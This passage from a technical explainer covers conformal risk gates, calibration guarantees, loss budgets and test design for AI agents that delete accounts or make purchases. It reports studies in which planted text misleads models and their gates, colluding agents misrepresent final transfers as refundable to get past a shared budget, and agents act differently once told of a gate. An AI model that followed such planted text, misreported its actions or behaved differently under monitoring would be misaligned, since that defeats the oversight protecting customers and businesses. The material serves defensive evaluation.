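The threshold comes from past cases with known right answers. Suppose the shop has 19 such requests and accepts a 10% chance of discarding the right option. It sorts the scores the model gave to the right options from lowest to highest: 0.12, 0.30, 0.41 and so on. With N past cases and an accepted error rate ε, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is (N + 1)ε rounded down. Here k is 20 × 0.10 = 2, so the threshold is 0.30.

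| Option | Score for "Close my account" | Score for "Permanently delete account 4471" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 4471 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Suspend 4471 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Delete 4417 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Cancel the subscription | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Not listed here | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| **Result** | Two options remain, so ask | One option remains, so act |

If a new request resembles the 19 old ones, the score of its right option is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest two places, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%.

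This argument doesn't depend on how good the scores are, but poor scores lead to more requests for help. GPT-3.5 favored certain letters regardless of the question. KnowNo still reached its target with that model, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the main model.

Strict targets need a lot of data. For an error rate of 1 in 10,000, k is zero unless the shop has at least 9,999 past cases, and when k is zero the program has to keep every option and always ask.

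A robot arm sorting food over several steps, with a target success rate of 75%, completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help in 92% of the trials. A gate can meet almost any target by asking for help often enough, so a guarantee means little without a figure for how often the gate asks. Kim and colleagues also used a conformal method to calculate margins for completeness estimates, but those margins were too wide for a strict gate.

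### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average over similar tasks and over possible sets of past cases, not the probability that a particular deletion is right. With only 19 past cases and a target of 90%, there is a 5% chance that the threshold keeps the right option less than 77% of the time. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter threshold so that the guarantee would hold for their particular set with 99% probability.

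KnowNo also assumes that people always answer correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. In kitchen tests, the robot had the right plan in 87% of cases but completed only 76% of the tasks. The assumption that people answer correctly is also doubtful for a shop, given how much overreach people approved in Yan's study.

Another gap is that the 10% target covers all requests together, so the error rate can be higher among the actions that go ahead without a question. Suppose the program discards the right option in 100 of 1,000 requests, as the target allows, and the gate lets 400 of the requests go ahead without a question. All 100 errors could be among those 400, an error rate of 25%.

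In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) limit the error rate among released outputs. In their example, a hospital's contract allows at most 5% of the answers its model releases to fail an automatic check. A limit on the long-run average would permit a cluster of failures in the first month, so they designed a bound that holds at every moment.

The method keeps a running score for each candidate threshold, starting at 1. At the largest step size the method allows, the score rises by 2.6% after each good output that the threshold would release and halves after each bad one. An unsafe threshold has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a score of 20, so the gate can start using a threshold once its score reaches 20. That takes 116 good outputs if there are no bad ones, and each bad one adds about 27 to the number required. Testing several thresholds at once raises the required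 score.

The resulting bound is slightly above 5% and tightens as the number of releases grows. It covers only errors the checker can detect, and it assumes that any change in the model's reliability is limited.

**A changed environment** can invalidate a guarantee. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, calibrated classifiers on one set of network traffic and applied them to another. The sets of retained labels never contained the correct label, even where the classifier's top choice was right in 78% of cases. At least 96% of these sets were empty, an obvious warning sign. A gate should therefore hold an action when no option reaches the threshold, as KnowNo does.

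**An adversary** can change the scores without changing the request. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open models on multiple-choice questions, then added an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. They also tested a gate that acts when only one option remains and otherwise asks a person. When the invented conversation changed the models' combined answer from right to wrong, the gate acted on the wrong answer in 12% of these cases, and in 71% for Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested.

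### From one step to a whole run

If each step has an error rate of at most α, the chance of at least one error in T steps can be as high as Tα. It reaches that limit when no two errors occur in the same run. A developer can divide the total allowed error rate among the steps (a Bonferroni correction), but each step then needs a stricter threshold and more past cases.

| Steps | Highest total error at 1% per step | Rate per step for a 5% total | Fewest past cases needed for each step |
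|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 1.67% | 59 |
| 6 | 6% | 0.83% | 119 |
| 50 | 50% | 0.10% | 999 |

Ren and colleagues avoid this by calibrating whole runs. For each past run, they record the lowest score the model gave to a right action at any step. If the right actions in an account closure scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.72, 0.88, 0.61 and 0.97, the run's score is 0.61. They set the threshold from these lowest scores and apply it at every step. Limiting the error rate for the whole run to 5% then requires at least 19 past runs, however long the plan is. Errors within a run can depend on each other in any way, but future runs must resemble the past ones. As Lin and colleagues point out, such assumptions often fail because agents interact with their environment over many steps.

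*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) applies the same idea to a three-stage program that finds names in text, matches them to a database and classifies them. With a target of 90%, PASC covered all three stages in 96.4% of cases, but in only 82% of the hardest fifth of cases. Dividing the error allowance among the stages gave 93.4%, and calibrating each stage at 90% gave 86.5%. With a target of 80%, PASC fell short at 76.6%, while dividing the allowance gave 88.7%.

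Calibrating whole runs requires the scores from every stage, but a company that buys its identity check from one vendor and its export tool from another may have only a separate error guarantee for each. Li tried to tighten the Bonferroni limit in this situation by measuring how often the errors of two stages overlap. The limit became only 0.6% tighter on average, compared with 13.7% when Li could test both stages together on enough cases.

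Some guarantees for whole runs also depend on being able to undo steps. *CPNav* (2026) uses the worst step score to guide a robot searching for an object. The proof that the robot will probably reach its goal assumes that it can backtrack and try every action above the threshold, which an agent cannot do after deleting the wrong account.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, control the risk of accepting a run in which any step failed. They combine the risk scores of the steps into one score, 1 − Π(1 − s_j), and accept runs below a threshold. The threshold λ is the highest value that satisfies

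(1 + number of past failures accepted at λ) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of past runs. They compared several gates on a simple question-answering program, with a target of 0.08, after making it harder for the program to find the right passage. The risk figures come from the period after this change and the intervention rates from the whole test.

| What the gate scores | Risk | Runs stopped or escalated |
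|---|---|---|
| Final answer, with a fixed cutoff | 0.176 | 63% |
| Final answer, with a conformal threshold | 0.317 | 45% |
| Retrieved passage, with a conformal threshold | 0.001 | 74% |
| Whole run, with a conformal threshold | 0.000 | 68% |

Scoring only the final answer missed retrieval failures. Similarly, checking only the deletion call would miss an empty export. But the safer gates stopped more than two-thirds of the runs.

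The risk in the table is the number of accepted runs that fail, divided by the number of all runs. A gate that accepts 20% of runs could therefore meet the 0.08 target even if 40% of the accepted runs failed.

The exact guarantee also no longer applied after the change. Opoku and Banahene give a looser guarantee that adds a margin for drift. In a similar test, the median margin was 0.675, far above the target of 0.08, although the measured risk was only 0.003. The margin was too large to be a useful limit on errors, but it was useful as a warning that the old data no longer fitted.

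### Many agents and one risk limit

Small risks also add up across agents. If each of 10,000 deletions has a 0.1% chance of causing a $2,000 loss, the expected loss is $2 per deletion and $20,000 in total. If the errors have a common cause, such as a broken export tool, most of the damage can occur at once.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulate this problem in *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026). Fifty purchasing agents can each place orders of up to $50,000, and the company tolerates a total unrecoverable loss of $250,000. A price alert then gives all the agents a reason to buy at the same time. Gates that check orders one at a time approve every purchase, and losses exceed the limit in all 300 runs.

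| Number of agents | Average loss relative to the limit |
|---|---|
| 50 | 2.4 times |
| 200 | 9.7 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times |

Their remedy is a shared budget for irreversible losses. Before each purchase, a program outside the agents' control charges the budget for the loss likely to remain after any recovery. Because recovery is uncertain, the program charges a high estimate, 52% of the purchase value, although the average loss is 25%. It refuses any purchase that would push total charges over the budget. Average losses then stayed near 48% of the budget for every number of agents, and no run with 50 agents exceeded it.

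The budget allowed only 14% of the purchases proposed during the rush, and once it ran out, ordinary purchases also had to wait until the next period.

How to set the charges remains unsolved. Losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs when the charges were half the correct amount, and in 77% when colluding agents misrepresented final transfers as refundable. When the event that triggered the purchases also reduced the average recovery from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs while the recorded balance still looked safe. Raising the charges during the rush of purchases helped only if the program detected the problem almost immediately.

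A shop could give its agents a daily budget for permanent deletions, but it would need to know how much harm a wrong deletion does and how often wrong deletions happen together. *CASEL* (2026) tested a harm budget for agents doing long tasks. Actual harm from actions that ran without intervention exceeded the budget by 10% in one setting and 2% in another.

### How many test cases a gate needs

Suppose a gate allows n deletions in a test and none is wrong. If the true error rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p requires this probability to be at most 0.05, so the test needs about 3/p allowed deletions.

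| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A single error raises the required number of cases from 30,000 to about 47,000. Even with no errors in 300 runs with the shared budget, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler calculate a 95% upper limit of 1.3% on the error rate. At 200 allowed deletions a day, the shop would need 150 days to collect 30,000 cases. A test of that size is realistic only with automatic checks or a copy of the system, and the cases must still resemble real requests.

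**A gate's error rate depends only on the actions it would allow.** Average calibration can hide errors among them. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 proposed deletions have perfectly calibrated scores below the threshold. The other 2,000 score above it, with a mean confidence of 99.5%, but only 97% are right. The expected calibration error is low, at 0.2 × 0.025 = 0.005, yet the gate allows six times as many errors as the scores imply.

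**The cases also have to be independent.** Six tool calls from one account closure are not, because one misread account number can cause errors in several of them. If each run has m calls and their errors have correlation ρ, n calls provide about as much evidence as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With six calls per run and a correlation of 0.5, 30,000 calls are equivalent to about 8,600 independent ones. *CASEL* avoids the problem by keeping one random step from each of 40,000 calibration runs.

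To calculate a margin of error, the shop should resample whole runs and recalculate the result each time. If the test includes several attempts at the same task, the shop should resample tasks instead. Kang and colleagues did this for their reversibility gate with Qwen3-8B on the airline tasks and estimated a gain in reward of 0.119, with a 95% interval of 0.057 to 0.184. They had to exclude runs that ended in a technical error, which could bias the result if the gate made such errors more or less common.

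### Runs that the gate stops

If a gate stops suspicious runs before a refund, the runs that reach a later deletion will be safer than average. Their success rate therefore doesn't show how a new gate without that early check would perform.

The shop can estimate how the stopped runs would have ended by letting a random sample of them continue on a copy of the system. Suppose the gate stops 400 of 1,000 closures and the shop continues 40 of the stopped runs. Each sampled run represents ten stopped runs, so if 12 fail, about 120 of the 400 would have failed and about 280 would have succeeded. The sample has to be random because staff who chose runs that looked harmless would underestimate the failures.

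### Replays and live trials

In a replay, such as Waghmare and Sufi's comparison of gates, a developer applies a new gate to recorded runs. This requires few resources and can show which recorded actions the gate would have held, but not what the agent would have done next.

How well recorded runs can test a gate depends on what the gate does. *SafeMCP* (2026) uses recorded runs for guards that only stop a run, because the run is the same up to the point where the guard stops it. For guards that steer the agent, it uses live runs. Handing a step to another model changes the run even more. *The Replay Gap* (2026) found that after an early change of model, 92–97% of the later decisions in a replay were judged against situations that no longer applied.

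Agents may also behave differently if they know about the gate. In *agent-risk* (2026), announcing the gate in the prompt made agents abandon tasks more often than a replay had predicted. Results with an unannounced gate were consistent with the replay.

The shop can therefore use replays to reject gates that miss known errors or hold too many good deletions. To find out how many closures customers and agents complete, it needs a live trial, ideally on a copy of its systems with real reviewers.

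### Tests with planted text

Ordinary cases don't show how a gate responds to deliberately misleading information. To test this, the shop can make a second version of each test closure that is identical except for one false statement, such as a customer note claiming that staff have already checked the export. It can then count how often the gate holds a wrong deletion in the original but allows it in the altered version.

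The test should include cases in which the agent is already unsure. When Hu and Su planted misleading text in a random 10% of questions, coverage of those questions fell by 14 percentage points. When they planted it in the 10% with the lowest confidence, coverage of those questions fell by 40 points, but coverage across all questions fell only from 90% to 86%. A team that monitored only average coverage could easily miss such an attack.

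A stricter threshold makes the gate less likely to act on planted answers, but it also makes the gate act without help less often. When Hu and Su reduced the accepted error rate from 10% to 5%, the gate acted on the planted answer in 1.9% of the cases where the models had switched to it, down from 12.1%. It acted without help on 2.6% of all questions with planted text, down from 9.2%.

The same text can also mislead many agents at once. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined recorded runs in which agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of the runs with a given instruction included the same external action, such as a payment. Runs in which agents read the same misleading text therefore don't count as independent tests.

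### Comparing two gates

As a hypothetical example, suppose the shop runs 1,000 account closures through each of two gates on a copy of its systems. The agent proposes a wrong deletion in 40 of them. Twenty of the 1,000 accounts belong to businesses. A wrong deletion costs $20,000 for a business account and $200 for an ordinary one. Gate A sends every deletion to a reviewer, while gate B sends only those with confidence below 0.99.

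| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals requested | 1,000 | 150 |
| Wrong deletions let through | 20 | 16 |
| Business accounts among them | 0 | 1 |
| Harm let through | $4,000 | $23,000 |
| Correct closures finished, of 960 | 941 | 958 |

Gate B requests far fewer approvals, finishes more closures and lets fewer wrong deletions through, but it causes almost six times as much harm. The difference in harm comes entirely from one business account. The test included only 20 business accounts, so the results are consistent with gate A wrongly deleting up to 14% of them and gate B up to 22%. The shop can't yet tell which gate is safer for businesses.

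It could run a larger test with more business accounts. In the meantime, it could use gate B but send every business deletion to a reviewer, which would add at most 20 approvals. Results from *CASEL* support taking the loss into account this way. Ranking actions by the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it would cause, rather than by uncertainty alone, roughly halved the average harm from allowed actions, measured across all levels of coverage.
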